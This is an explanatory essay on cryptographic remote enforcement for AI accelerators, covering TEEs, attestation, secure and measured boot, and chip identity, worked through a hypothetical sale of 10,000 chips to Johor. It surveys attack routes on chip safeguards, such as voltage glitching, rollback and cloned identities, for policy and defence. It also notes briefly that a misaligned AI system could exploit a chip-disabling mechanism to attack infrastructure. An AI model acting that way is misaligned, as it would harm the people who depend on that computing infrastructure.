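# Cryptographic techniques for remote enforcement on AI chips

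## What remote enforcement asks of a chip, and of whom it must be protected

Remote enforcement on AI chips means checking from a distance whether a chip is operating within set rules, and limiting or stopping it if it is not. The chips are accelerators, which are data-centre processors, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), with circuits suited to the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Governments already restrict who may buy the most powerful accelerators, chiefly through United States export controls aimed at China, but these controls apply mainly at the point of sale. Remote enforcement would extend them throughout the chip's working life by building part of the rule into the hardware.

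*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) briefly describes the idea. Modified chips might attest to a regulator that they are operating legitimately, and "cease to operate if not". Attesting means sending a signed statement that the regulator can check. A specialised co-processor, a small second processor on the chip, would hold a digitally signed certificate. The regulator would renew the authorisation periodically, the chip's producer could administer the renewals, and new rules could arrive as software updates. A chip with an expired or illegitimate licence would stop working or run more slowly. The paper's main example is export control, which now has to sort buyers by country and company because officials cannot see what a chip does after the sale.

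The paper devotes one sentence to whether remote enforcement could be built, stating that it "could leverage existing cryptographic technology", and cites two works. The first is Maria Sommerhalder's five-page chapter on hardware security modules in the 2023 handbook *Trends in Data Protection and Encryption Technologies*, edited by Mulder, Mermoud and colleagues. These modules are hardened devices that store cryptographic keys and use them internally, and banks and card-payment systems rely on them. The second is Sabt, Achemlal and Bouabdallah's *Trusted Execution Environment* (2015), on the isolated part of a processor that protects its code and data from the rest of the system. Both technologies are widely used, but neither is enough by itself to control an accelerator against its owner's wishes.

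Sastry and his co-authors called this kind of enforcement "highly speculative" and its feasibility and robustness "unproven", and they left out many of the security and engineering details. They also thought its drawbacks serious enough that it may be warranted only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high, because criminals or a misaligned AI system could use a remote mechanism for disabling chips to attack computing infrastructure.

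### 10,000 accelerators in Johor

Suppose an American company sells 10,000 accelerators to a data-centre operator in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, on condition that the chips stay there and run only under a renewable licence. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes Johor as Malaysia's top data-centre hub, now under pressure from new US curbs. On 24 November 2026 the US blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, along with six related entities in the region.

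Under Malaysian rules, a distant seller can learn little about who uses its chips. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that the country requires no licence to import AI chips and does not require data centres to disclose their end users. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export US AI chips. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers and caps Chinese business at 49% of the services they offer. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that the Malaysian government was considering a law to monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips.

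Permits and inspections catch some smuggling. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of AI servers falsely declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). But an inspection only shows where a chip is on that day. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool the inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

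The seller and the US regulator therefore want to be able to check, after delivery, whether these are the same 10,000 chips that left the factory, whether they are still in Johor, whether their built-in software has known vulnerabilities, and whether anyone has used them beyond the terms of the licence.

Regulators would also like to know who is using the chips, but the hardware can help much less with this. Industry estimates in Teoh's article suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, and the new US curbs extend to remote access. A customer in Shanghai can rent an accelerator that never leaves Johor. The chip may be able to report its identity, its software and perhaps how much arithmetic it has done, but not which company is behind an account. Regulators still need the operator's customer records to learn that, and some reason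 to believe them.

The operator has good reasons to limit what its chips reveal. Its customers' models, code and data are commercial secrets, and it may not want competitors to learn who those customers are or how busy its machines are. It will also want assurance that no foreign official, thief or software fault can shut those machines down. Designers have tried to protect privacy by limiting what information leaves the chip. The location check that CNAS favours would give only the chip's maximum distance from a known server, which may be enough to show that it is not in China without showing which building it is in. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) likewise proposes to verify approximate locations, and to let parties check claims about a model without seeing one another's secrets. The operator might still be wary because of the Clipper chip, a US National Security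 Agency device that was supposed to increase security but contained a back door for government officials.

American lawmakers are already asking for part of this. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025 but not yet passed, would require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster's account is suggestive at most. It also covers only location, which is a small part of what the Johor sale would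 need.

### Four functions

A scheme for the Johor chips would have to do the following:

- Identify the chip. Each accelerator needs an identity that nobody can copy into another device. Otherwise a single chip left behind in Johor, or a computer imitating one, could answer for thousands that have gone.
- Report its state. The verifier, meaning whoever checks the reports, needs a true and current account of the chip's software and settings, and in this case evidence of its location.
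- Refuse unlicensed work. A report stops nothing by itself. If the licence lapses, the chip has to halt or slow down even when its owner has cut it off from the internet.
- Survive tampering. Identity, reporting and refusal all have to go on working while somebody with tools, time and spare chips tries to defeat them.

The 2024 proposal describes reporting and refusal. It assumes a reliable identity, and it mentions tamper resistance mostly as a hope that hardware would be difficult and expensive to modify because it is difficult to manufacture.

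Some of these functions are closer to ready than others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rates remote attestation on existing commercial hardware as near-term, meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Hardware-enforced licences and off-switches still require research and development, as does attestation that can withstand a hostile state. Ansari based the grades on published accounts, using the more conservative one where sources disagreed, and did not test any chips. The grades are a reasonable guide to the order of difficulty, but a less reliable guide to how long each step would take.

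### The cryptographic parts

Six ideas recur in nearly every design.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The standard function SHA-256 turns any input, from one word to a whole program, into 64 hexadecimal digits, and nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Changing a single letter produces an obviously different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

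A public-key signature lets one party sign a message and anyone else check the signature. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, a long-established scheme, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. To sign the number 4, the signer computes 4⁷ and takes the remainder after division by 33, which is 16. Anyone can then check that 16³ leaves a remainder of 4. If someone changes the message to 5, the check fails. Real keys are so large that no published method can practically derive the private key from the public one on today's computers.

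A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or thing. The maker might sign "this key belongs to accelerator 4,117", and a regulator who knows only the maker's public key could then recognise any of the 10,000 chips. Sastry and his co-authors also used "certificate" for the permission to run, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) does the same when it describes a co-processor that needs an "ongoing" signed certificate. Because that permission expires, unlike the chip's identity, "licence" is the clearer word for it.

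A nonce is a random number used only once to show that a message is fresh. Without one, the Johor operator could record a chip's report in January and replay it in June, after the chip had gone. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calculated a probability of about 10⁻²⁵ that a new 128-bit nonce would match any nonce from 36 trillion earlier licences.

Firmware is the built-in software that starts a chip and manages functions such as clock speed, memory and security checks. Unlike the circuits, it can change after the sale. An update could make the Johor chips run at a tenth of their speed when a licence expires, and a forged update could remove that limit, so a well-designed chip checks the maker's signature before it runs any firmware.

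One-time-programmable fuses are bits of memory that can change once and never change back. They suit data that must survive a software change, such as a key or a counter. In one of Petrie's designs, each licence uses up one bit, so the owner cannot reverse the count, and 2,000 bits are enough for five years of daily licences.

A check on accelerator 4,117 would combine most of these. The regulator sends a nonce. The chip hashes its firmware and signs the hash and the nonce with its private key. The regulator then verifies the maker's certificate for that key, the signature and the nonce, and compares the hash with that of the approved firmware. Forging such a reply without the key would be extremely hard. But the mathematics does not guarantee that the chip hashed the firmware it is actually running, or that no second copy of the private key exists. Both depend on the hardware, which is in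 the owner's building.

### Protecting a rule from the chip's owner

Much of this technology is already sold for a different purpose. In confidential computing, a cloud customer uses a trusted execution environment to hide its data from the company that operates the machine. For example, a hospital might rent accelerators to analyse patient records, and send the encrypted records only after the hardware attests that it is running the expected software in isolation.

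Remote enforcement has to protect a distant authority's rule from the chip's owner. The hospital can respond to a bad report by withholding its data, but a regulator has nothing comparable to withhold unless the maker has designed the chip to depend on something the regulator supplies, such as a licence. The incentives also differ, because a cloud company that took apart its own processors to spy on a tenant would risk its business for one customer's data, whereas an owner who defeats a licence gains unrestricted use of the chip and can practise on a few chips before attacking the rest.

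Researchers broadly agree that current products fall short of this. Ansari cites a report by the research organisation RAND on governance mechanisms built into hardware, which found that the existing security features on accelerators such as Nvidia's H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", because they were meant for clouds in which several customers share hardware. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report broadly in favour of on-chip controls, says that designers of commercial security technology do not usually plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers the relevant features in current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust. It notes that most high-performance chips do not appear to follow important practices such as attack testing by leading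 outside experts, and warns that fixing a flaw could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also judges existing chips likely insecure, though it assumes the most capable state attackers and admits that confidence is difficult. These judgements are mostly inferred from design goals and track records, and they do not establish how much a successful attack would cost.

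Some products already restrict their owners, which is a reason for optimism. CNAS notes that the iPhone's hardware prevents the installation of unauthorised applications, and that many multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. These examples seem closer to remote enforcement than confidential computing is, because the maker wants to constrain the person holding the device. But phones and gaming computers are much less valuable targets than a data centre full of AI chips. CNAS estimated that leading firms could close the remaining gaps with 18 months to four years of work, and that the hardest gap was adequate protection against tampering.

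### Three adversaries

Whether a chip is secure depends on who is attacking it. Ansari sorts attackers into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states, and CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. For the Johor chips, a careless reseller, a smuggling firm and a state with a laboratory cover most of that range.

The careless reseller buys some of the accelerators when the operator upgrades, does not look hard at the next buyer, and lets the firmware go out of date, but has no plan to break anything. Very little currently prevents such a sale. CNAS reports that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while exposing one can take investigators years. Fairly ordinary measures would help. For example, if a chip stops without a fresh licence, the new owner has to come back and ask for one, which reveals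 the careless sale. If a reseller did try to evade enforcement, it would probably do what Ansari expects of commercial actors and either tamper with weakly protected firmware or exploit mistakes in how a chip checks its licence. Existing techniques can in principle deal with both.

A smuggling firm intends from the start to move chips secretly and in bulk, and it has shell companies, false customs papers and money to help it do so. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges over 917 smuggled servers, which would hold more than 7,000 chips at eight accelerators per server, a common configuration. Ansari thinks that groups at this level could also use commercially available equipment for some physical attacks, such as inferring a secret from a chip's power consumption or disturbing its voltage as it checks a licence. The main adversary Petrie considers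 is richer still, a clandestine project with a billion dollars and considerable hardware expertise. His stated aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

For this kind of attacker the question is whether the attack pays. Let F be the one-off cost of finding a method, c the cost of applying it to each chip, N the number of chips and v what an unlocked chip is worth to the firm. The attack is worthwhile if

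F + N × c < N × v.

Spread over 10,000 chips, $20 million of research adds only $2,000 per chip, so a high fixed cost, F, is weak protection for a large consignment. The cost per chip, c, matters more. If all 10,000 chips held the same secret, extracting it from one would bring c close to zero for the others, so Petrie advises that any secret on a chip should be unique to it. Ansari's similar standard for commercial and non-state attackers is that evading the rule should cost more than obeying it.

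A state with a laboratory does not need to make a profit, and its engineers can strip a chip's packaging, probe the circuits and edit them with a focused ion beam. Ansari argues that even a state could not plausibly do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and that the more serious danger is a back door its agents insert during design or manufacture, which would be present in a whole production run. The point about scale seems right, provided that each chip needs separate treatment. Against such states, Ansari would accept chips that reveal tampering rather than prevent it, an approach modeled on international nuclear inspections. That works against a government that wants to appear compliant and has agreed to let inspectors in. But Petrie's more ambitious threat model includes a state that unlocks the chips openly, and evidence of tampering would not deter it.

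## The 2015 definition of a trusted execution environment, used as a checklist

Sastry and his co-authors cited *Trusted Execution Environment* as evidence that regulators could control AI chips with existing technology. Sabt, Achemlal and Bouabdallah wrote the paper because there was no agreed definition of a trusted execution environment (TEE). Engineers commonly understood a TEE as an isolated place where applications run securely whatever happens in the rest of the system. The three researchers found the existing definitions inconsistent and vague, and thought this led people to confuse TEEs with related ideas such as the "secure execution environment". The distinction matters for remote enforcement because an environment can be secure without giving a distant party any way to check it.

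Definitions of a TEE have remained inconsistent since the 2015 paper. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026), a study of how to explain TEEs to non-experts, collects definitions that differ considerably. Only some include proof to remote parties, and one describes a feature of IBM's AIX operating system that simply refuses to run programs whose integrity it cannot validate. *Trusted Execution Environment Provisioning (TEEP) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, requires that no code outside the environment can read or alter the data inside it, but leaves open whether the data must also be protected from someone who takes the machine apart. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully tell the regulator of the Johor chips that they contain a TEE, and the regulator would learn very little from that.

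### The definition

Zobaed and Salehi (2023), in *Confidential Computing across Edge-to-Cloud for Machine Learning*, restate much of the 2015 paper, describing a TEE as a tamper-resistant processing environment that runs on a separation kernel, a small layer that keeps parts of a system apart. *Sharing without Showing* (2024) gives a similar definition and includes remote attestation, the signed proof of what hardware and software a device is running. *Blockchain based Resource Governance for Decentralized Web Environments* (2023) lists three guarantees: the code that runs is authentic, its state stays intact while it runs, and the code and data it keeps in permanent storage stay confidential. However, it credits them to a different 2015 work, by McGillion and colleagues.

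For accelerator 4,117 in Johor, authenticity would mean that the program checking its licence is the one the maker signed. Integrity would mean that the operator cannot change "expired" to "valid" in memory during the check. Confidentiality would keep the chip's private key secret, and attestation would let the regulator confirm all three from Washington.

"Tamper-resistant" is a weaker claim than it sounds. According to *A survey on the (in)security of Trusted Execution Environments* (Muñoz, Rios and colleagues, 2023), a TEE protects against some physical attacks but isn't meant to stop those that break open the chip's package. That limit is reasonable for a phone, but not for the Johor chips, because their owner can practise such attacks on a few of them.

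### The building blocks

The separation kernel divides a machine into partitions that can communicate only through a controlled interface. It may combine hardware, firmware and software, and it divides processor time as well as memory among the partitions. On an accelerator, one partition might hold the licence checker and another the customer's training job, so that nothing in the job could alter the licence. The kernel should also be much simpler than an ordinary operating system, because every line must be correct. A companion paper, *The Dual-Execution-Environment Approach* (Sabt, Achemlal and Bouabdallah, 2015), compares three technologies for running a protected environment beside an ordinary one. It finds that bare-metal hypervisors, which run several operating systems directly on the hardware, are poorly suited to high-assurance security, even though they might make the whole system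 safer.

In secure boot, each piece of start-up software checks the next before running it, so a modified licence checker should never run.

Secure scheduling decides when the protected code gets the processor. Zobaed and Salehi explain that, in the usual design, protected tasks should not make the main operating system less responsive, so the scheduler can often interrupt them. A regulator would instead want the licence check to run on time, even if a training job has to wait. Cloud TEEs do not guarantee that protected code will run on time either. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's protection for virtual machines, the operator's software controls scheduling and may terminate a protected machine at any time. Customers who need guaranteed availability have to get it another way, such as renting from several clouds.

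The protected and ordinary environments also have to exchange messages, which creates new ways to attack. Zobaed and Salehi list four from the 2015 paper: flooding the TEE with messages, corrupting the data passed to it, removing memory that both sides share, and leaving it waiting indefinitely for an answer. The last is the easiest for the Johor operator. Licences would reach the chip through the operator's network and host computer, so the operator could withhold a message that revoked one. The chip therefore has to treat a missing reply as a refusal once a deadline has passed.

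Secure storage must keep data secret, unaltered and fresh. Zobaed and Salehi describe the usual method, sealed storage, which combines a key that only the TEE can use, encryption that exposes any alteration, and protection against rollback. For example, if a chip's licence count has reached 100 and the operator can restore a copy of the memory from when it was 40, the chip may accept 60 old licences again. Encryption does not prevent this, because the old copy is genuine.

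*Rollbaccine* (2025), which deals with rollback attacks on stored data, distinguishes detecting a rollback from recovering after one. A system that only detects rollbacks will never run on stale data, but it may lose its current data and stop. That could be a disaster for a hospital, but it is close to ideal for a licence, because an operator who tampers with the counter loses the use of the chip. Accidental faults would have the same effect, so an honest operator would need some way to get a chip working again.

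Trusted input and output protects the path between the TEE and devices such as keyboards and sensors. It was originally meant to stop malicious applications from recording keystrokes, capturing the screen or imitating a login page. A licence checker on an accelerator would need an equally reliable path to the clock, any tamper sensors, and the circuits that set the chip's speed. If the owner can feed the checker a false time, it will accept an expired licence even if the checker itself is perfectly protected.

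### What the trust function measures

In computing, an entity is usually called "trusted" if it has consistently behaved as expected and will keep doing so. Zobaed and Salehi, following the 2015 paper, distinguish static from dynamic trust. Static trust comes from an evaluation done before anyone uses the system. The main standard for these evaluations is the Common Criteria, which has seven assurance levels. A higher level means evaluators have examined the product more thoroughly. Dynamic trust depends on the state of the running system and needs repeated assessment.

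A TEE falls in between, and they call its trust semi-dynamic. Evaluators certify the design, the system checks at each start-up that it is loading the certified version, and after that the separation kernel is supposed to keep the code intact. The level of trust should therefore not change while the system runs. The certification may be fairly modest, since the protection profile (a standard set of security requirements) published by GlobalPlatform, an industry association, conforms to level 2 of the seven.

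To express how much trust a particular TEE deserves, Sabt and his co-authors proposed a function:

f(TEE, protection profile, root of trust, measurements)

The function's first input is the protection profile under which evaluators certified the TEE. The second is the reliability of the root of trust, which is the hardware and first code on which every later check depends. The third is the measurements, which are hashes of the code that show only whether it is intact. Zobaed and Salehi call the function "a quantitative basis" for weighing trust, but they give no scale for the result and no rule for combining the inputs. The function seems more useful as a reminder of what to ask than as something a regulator could calculate.

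The function also leaves out much that the regulator would want to know. Suppose accelerator 4,117 has a sound root of trust and runs certified firmware whose hash matches the approved one. If a researcher then publishes a serious flaw in that firmware, the hash still matches. The function reflects the discovery only if somebody withdraws the certificate or removes the hash from the approved list. It also doesn't estimate what an attack would cost for the first chip or for each one after it.

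The measurements have limits too. *INTCC* (2026), which examines confidential computing for interactive work, points out that attestation ties trust to the code and data loaded at the start, but someone fine-tuning a model may keep adding new code. Some systems can also take measurements later. Intel TDX, which protects virtual machines, has five measurement registers, and software can update four of them while the machine runs.

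A hash is also useless without a reliable value to compare it with. According to *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild TEE software and get the same hash, auditing and compiling the source code takes time and expertise that most end users lack. A regulator could hire experts, but they would still need the source code and a build process that gives the same result every time. Without both, the regulator would have to trust the maker to say which hash is correct.

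### TEEs and their relatives

Several older kinds of hardware do part of the same job. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security component, often a separate chip on a computer's motherboard, that holds keys and records hashes of the software that starts up. Muñoz and colleagues write that TEEs emerged partly because TPMs were unsuitable for phones, given their cost and phones' limited battery and computing power. A secure element is a small protected computer, such as the one in a payment card, that can run its own programs, unlike a TPM. Hardware security modules (HSMs), which Sastry and his co-authors also cited, are separate devices connected to a computer directly or over a network.

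| | Where it sits | What it does | Possible use in the Johor scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | Inside the main processor | Runs approved programs in isolation | Check licences on the accelerator |
| TPM | Often a separate chip on the motherboard | Stores keys, records and signs hashes | Report the host computer's software |
| Secure element | A small separate or embedded chip | Stores keys and runs small programs | Hold a chip's key and licence counter |
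| HSM | A dedicated device | Creates keys, signs and encrypts | Guard the regulator's signing key |

GlobalPlatform's *The Trusted Execution Environment* (2015) places the TEE between an ordinary operating system and a secure element. The TEE can use the main processor's speed, while the secure element generally gives better protection against physical attack. But these labels are a poor guide to particular products. Zobaed and Salehi count SIM cards as secure elements, which they call tamper-resistant, whereas Muñoz and colleagues say SIMs lacked the TPM chip's resistance to tampering and were not reliable secure elements.

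The location of the device matters at least as much. A TPM on the motherboard can report accurately on the host computer while the accelerators beside it run without a licence. A secure element could do better, but only if the accelerator's own circuits do not work without its authorisation. If that authorisation is just a signal on a wire, the owner can attack the wire. This is the main argument for putting the licence check inside the accelerator, even though an HSM would probably protect a key better.

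### The record of TrustZone

The 2015 paper used its definition to compare academic and industrial TEEs built on Arm TrustZone, the technology behind most TEEs in phones, and discussed some known attacks. Zobaed and Salehi criticise the paper for covering only TrustZone and including systems that are now obsolete, and Muñoz and colleagues for not analysing the main reasons for attacks. But TrustZone is still a good test of the idea, because manufacturers have put it in hundreds of millions of devices and attackers have had years to study it.

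A TrustZone processor runs in either a "secure world" or a "normal world". The hardware prevents normal-world software from directly accessing secure resources, and on phone-class processors a program called the secure monitor switches between the two worlds (Pinto and Santos, 2019). Software in the secure world has to provide much of what the definition requires beyond this isolation, including storage and attestation.

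That software has had many flaws. In *SoK* (2020), Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues examined 207 bug reports from 2013 to mid-2018, mostly on TEEs from Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei, Nvidia and Linaro. They rated 53 of the 124 reports from a public vulnerability database as critical and 27 as severe. These top two categories made up 65% of the 124, compared with 30% for the Linux operating system over the same period.

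The comparison depends heavily on Qualcomm's TEE, which accounts for 92 of the 124 reports and 52 of the 53 critical ones. The researchers warn that this may only show that Qualcomm and its users report flaws more diligently. Without Qualcomm, the share in the top two categories falls to 9 of 32, about the same as for Linux. Nvidia's TEE, which was for Arm-based processors and not data-centre GPUs, had ten reports, five of them severe and none critical. The figures are good evidence that small, security-critical software still contains serious mistakes, but they do not establish that it is worse than other software.

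Cerdeira and colleagues found three main causes. Programmers had made ordinary errors, such as failing to check the size of an input. The TEEs often lacked defences that modern operating systems have had for years, such as randomising where programs are placed in memory. Designers had overlooked ways the hardware could leak secrets, such as through the processor's caches. The researchers thought that up-to-date defences would make commercial TEEs significantly more secure, so neglect partly explains the TEEs' security record.

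One series of attacks on Qualcomm's TEE is especially relevant to remote enforcement. An attacker who could run only an ordinary application on a phone used several flaws in turn to take over the TEE's kernel without laboratory equipment, which put secrets such as disk-encryption keys at risk. The earlier steps gained high privileges in the phone's main operating system. A server's owner already has such privileges on the server, so the Johor operator would need fewer steps than the phone attacker. Another route went through Widevine, a program that protects films from copying, which shows that attackers can exploit code meant to restrict a device's user.

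TrustZone also creates a risk for the operator, because attackers can exploit bugs in trusted applications to compromise the rest of the device. For this reason, *Aster* (2024), a proposal for redesigning TEEs on Android phones, calls for limiting the memory that these applications can reach. A licence checker with the same privileges could expose every customer's model if someone broke into it. Isolation on an accelerator should therefore protect the licence checker from the customer's job and also stop the checker from reading that job.

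### A checklist for an accelerator

The definition, the building blocks and this record together suggest ten questions to ask about the Johor chips:

1. Isolation: Does a small separation kernel keep the licence checker and the customer's work apart, in both directions?
2. Authentic code: Does the chip refuse firmware that the maker has not signed, from the first instruction onwards?
3. Runtime integrity: Do the checker's memory and settings stay intact while it runs, even if the operator has full control of the host computer?
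4. Confidential storage: Does the private key stay inside the chip, and is it different on every chip?
5. Fresh storage: Does the chip detect an old copy of its licence counter or firmware?
6. Scheduling: Does the licence check run on time, whatever else the chip is doing?
7. Communication: Does the checker accept only a few simple messages, and does it handle malformed or missing ones safely?
8. Trusted input and output: Does it have its own path to the clock, the sensors and the controls that slow or stop the chip?
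9. Attestation: Can a distant verifier obtain a fresh signed report, and does it have an independent reason to believe the reference hashes?
10. Tamper resistance: Which physical attacks have independent testers tried, and what did success cost for the first chip and for each later one?

Even if an accelerator satisfied the first nine items, the scheme would still depend on the tenth. Based on the evidence from Ansari and CNAS, current accelerators are closer to satisfying the ninth than the tenth.

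### What the 2015 paper does not cover

The paper's survey covers processors with TrustZone, and GPUs raise further problems. Asmussen and Roitzsch (2026) note that existing TEEs still mostly target central processors (CPUs). Some accelerators have TEEs too, but a server then contains several different designs. This makes the server more complicated and enlarges the trusted computing base, meaning everything that has to work correctly for the security to hold. It is also difficult to set up secure communication between the different TEEs. They propose an alternative, TeeM3, which moves enforcement outside the processor cores so that one design can serve different kinds of core.

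Large AI models are trained on many accelerators at once, but the trust function assesses one TEE at a time. If all 10,000 Johor chips return valid reports, the regulator learns that each chip is in an approved state, but not whether the chips are serving thousands of small customers or training a single large model. To enforce a rule about the size of a training run, the regulator would also need trustworthy evidence about the connections between chips.

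For remote enforcement, the definition's biggest omission is that it does not provide for an authority that wants to stop the device. Phones offer a partial precedent. Muñoz and colleagues explain that a phone TEE's developer acts as a central authority and decides which new services may run inside it. But this gives the developer no control over what runs outside the TEE. Nothing in the definition prevents an operator from switching off the licence checker and continuing to use the rest of the chip.

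One remedy is to make the ordinary circuits depend on the protected ones, so that the accelerator stays off or slow until the checker approves it. The checker must also be able to run. *GAROTA* (2021) presents an "active" root of trust for microcontrollers, the simple processors in devices such as sensors. If anything interrupts its trusted code, the device resets, and after any reset the trusted code runs again in full. This is much closer to what a regulator needs than a TEE that only responds to queries. But a microcontroller is far simpler than an AI accelerator, and *GAROTA* does not show that the same guarantee would hold on a chip with thousands of arithmetic units and an owner who can open the package.

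## Giving each chip an identity and checking its firmware

The maker has to give accelerator 4,117 its identity in the factory, because once the chip is in Malaysia, nobody in Washington can tell whether a new public key comes from an accelerator or a laptop.

### From the factory to the first boot

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, describes most of the process. Adapted to the Johor sale, the steps are:

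1. Make a secret. Each chip needs its own long random number. The chip's random number generator can produce it, factory equipment can produce it and load it, or the maker can combine a number from each.
2. Store it. The factory burns the number into one-time-programmable fuses in scrambled form. When the power comes on, circuits inside the chip unscramble it, derive other keys from it and erase the working copy, so no software sees it.
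3. Derive an identity. The chip computes a private key from the secret, keeps it, and sends out the matching public key with a request for a certificate.
4. Certify the public key. A hardware security module connected to the production line signs the certificate with the maker's key. Caliptra's identity certificates are valid until the last second of the year 9999, so in practice they never expire.
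5. Record it. Someone enters the public key in a registry, with the chip's serial number, its buyer and the site where it has to stay.

Nvidia's H100 follows a similar pattern. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia burns a unique identity key into the chip's fuses during manufacture, and that the chip signs its reports with a separate attestation key. Nvidia has published few details, so the researchers pieced much of this together from patents, intercepted messages and public documents.

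Instead of storing the secret key, a chip can derive it from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences between chips, such as whether each memory cell settles to 0 or 1 at power-on. The output is slightly noisy, so the chip also stores correction data that lets it produce the same key every time. Someone who reads the fuses of a switched-off chip will not find the key, but the key still exists inside the chip while it is running.

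| Source of the secret | Who could know it | Cost of a factory leak | Can it change later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory equipment | The maker, and anyone who copies its records | Possibly every chip in the batch | No |
| The chip's own generator | Nobody, if the generator and the fuse-burning step are sound | Any chips whose secrets someone intercepted | No |
| A combination | Only someone who has both parts | Little, if only the factory's part leaks | No |
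| A PUF | Nobody, if the circuit is sound | Little, if the factory never reads out the key | Partly, since new correction data can produce a new key |

For remote enforcement, the first option looks clearly worse than the others, because a smuggler with the factory's list of secrets could imitate all 10,000 chips on one ordinary computer.

Risks remain in the factory even if no list of the chips' secrets exists. CHIPS Alliance warns that compromised equipment might load the same secret into several chips, or swap a chip's certificate request for one containing an attacker's key. Version 2 of Caliptra protects the integrity of these requests, but its specification leaves factory security to the manufacturer.

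Caliptra also has a partial remedy for a secret that leaks before delivery. The chip has two spare 16-byte slots of fuses, which the buyer can fill with fresh random data. After the next restart, the chip has a second identity that a thief who knows only the factory secret cannot reproduce. This design is meant to protect the buyer, but in Johor the buyer is the suspect, so the seller or the regulator would have to fill both slots and register the new identities before shipment. If they left a slot empty, the operator could fill it later and give the chip an identity that the regulator had never seen.

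### What a registry adds

A certificate shows that a chip is genuine, but not that it is one of the 10,000 sold to Johor. Without a list of those chips, the operator could answer the regulator's checks with other genuine accelerators, perhaps older ones it had bought second-hand. Nvidia's Device Identity Services, which the company describes as a publicly accessible web endpoint, already provides the certificates used for attestation. A regulator would also need to keep records of ownership, location, repairs and scrapping up to date for years.

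The registry can expose some factory fraud, because two chips of the same type with the same secret derive the same public key and would produce a duplicate entry if both were registered. But a clone can use the original's certificate without being registered. The regulator might then notice the clone only if both chips reported at the same time from different places, and a smuggler would have good reason to stop one of them from reporting.

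### Secure boot and measured boot

Even a reliable chip identity does not show what code the chip is running. Secure boot prevents the chip from running start-up code that lacks a valid signature. In measured boot, the chip records a hash of each piece of code, whether or not anyone has approved it.

Enforcement needs both secure boot and measured boot. Secure boot alone would make a chip reject firmware that the operator had modified, but the regulator could not tell whether the chip was running the current version or an older signed version with a known flaw. If the chip had only measured boot, it would run the modified firmware and record that it had done so, but the record would not stop an operator who had already disconnected the chip from the regulator.

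Secure boot and measured boot also cover some of each other's failures. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Part II* of their series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees that secure boot does not fully resist physical attacks. On a chip without suitable protection, a precisely timed voltage disturbance can make a false signature pass. Measured boot would still record a hash that doesn't match the approved firmware, unless the attacker disrupted that as well.

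The record works through a chain of hashes. The chip has a register that software cannot set directly. Software can only extend it, using the rule

new = H(old || measurement)

where H is a hash function and || means writing one value after the other. Each stage measures the next one before running it, so modified code goes into the record before it gets a chance to interfere.

In a toy version that can be checked by hand, every value has three digits, and H squares the combined number and keeps the remainder after division by 997. The register starts at 000. The first stage has the measurement 214, so the combined number is 000214, its square is 45,796, and the remainder is 931. The second stage has the measurement 507, so the chip squares 931,507 and takes the remainder again. Now suppose the operator changes one byte of the second stage, and its measurement becomes 508.

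| Boot stage | Approved measurement | Register afterwards | Altered measurement | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First firmware | 214 | 931 | 214 | 931 |
| 2. Main firmware | 507 | 766 | 508 | 388 |
| 3. Licence checker | 642 | 607 | 642 | 449 |

The licence checker is identical in both cases, but the register ends at 449 instead of 607. To hide the change, the altered firmware would have to find a false measurement that takes the register from 388 to 766. That would be easy with only a thousand possible values, but Caliptra's registers have 384 bits, which makes the search impractical.

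The regulator also needs a log of the individual measurements, which it can replay to check whether they produce the final value. The operator can store this log on an ordinary disk, because a false entry would make the replayed result differ from the final value.

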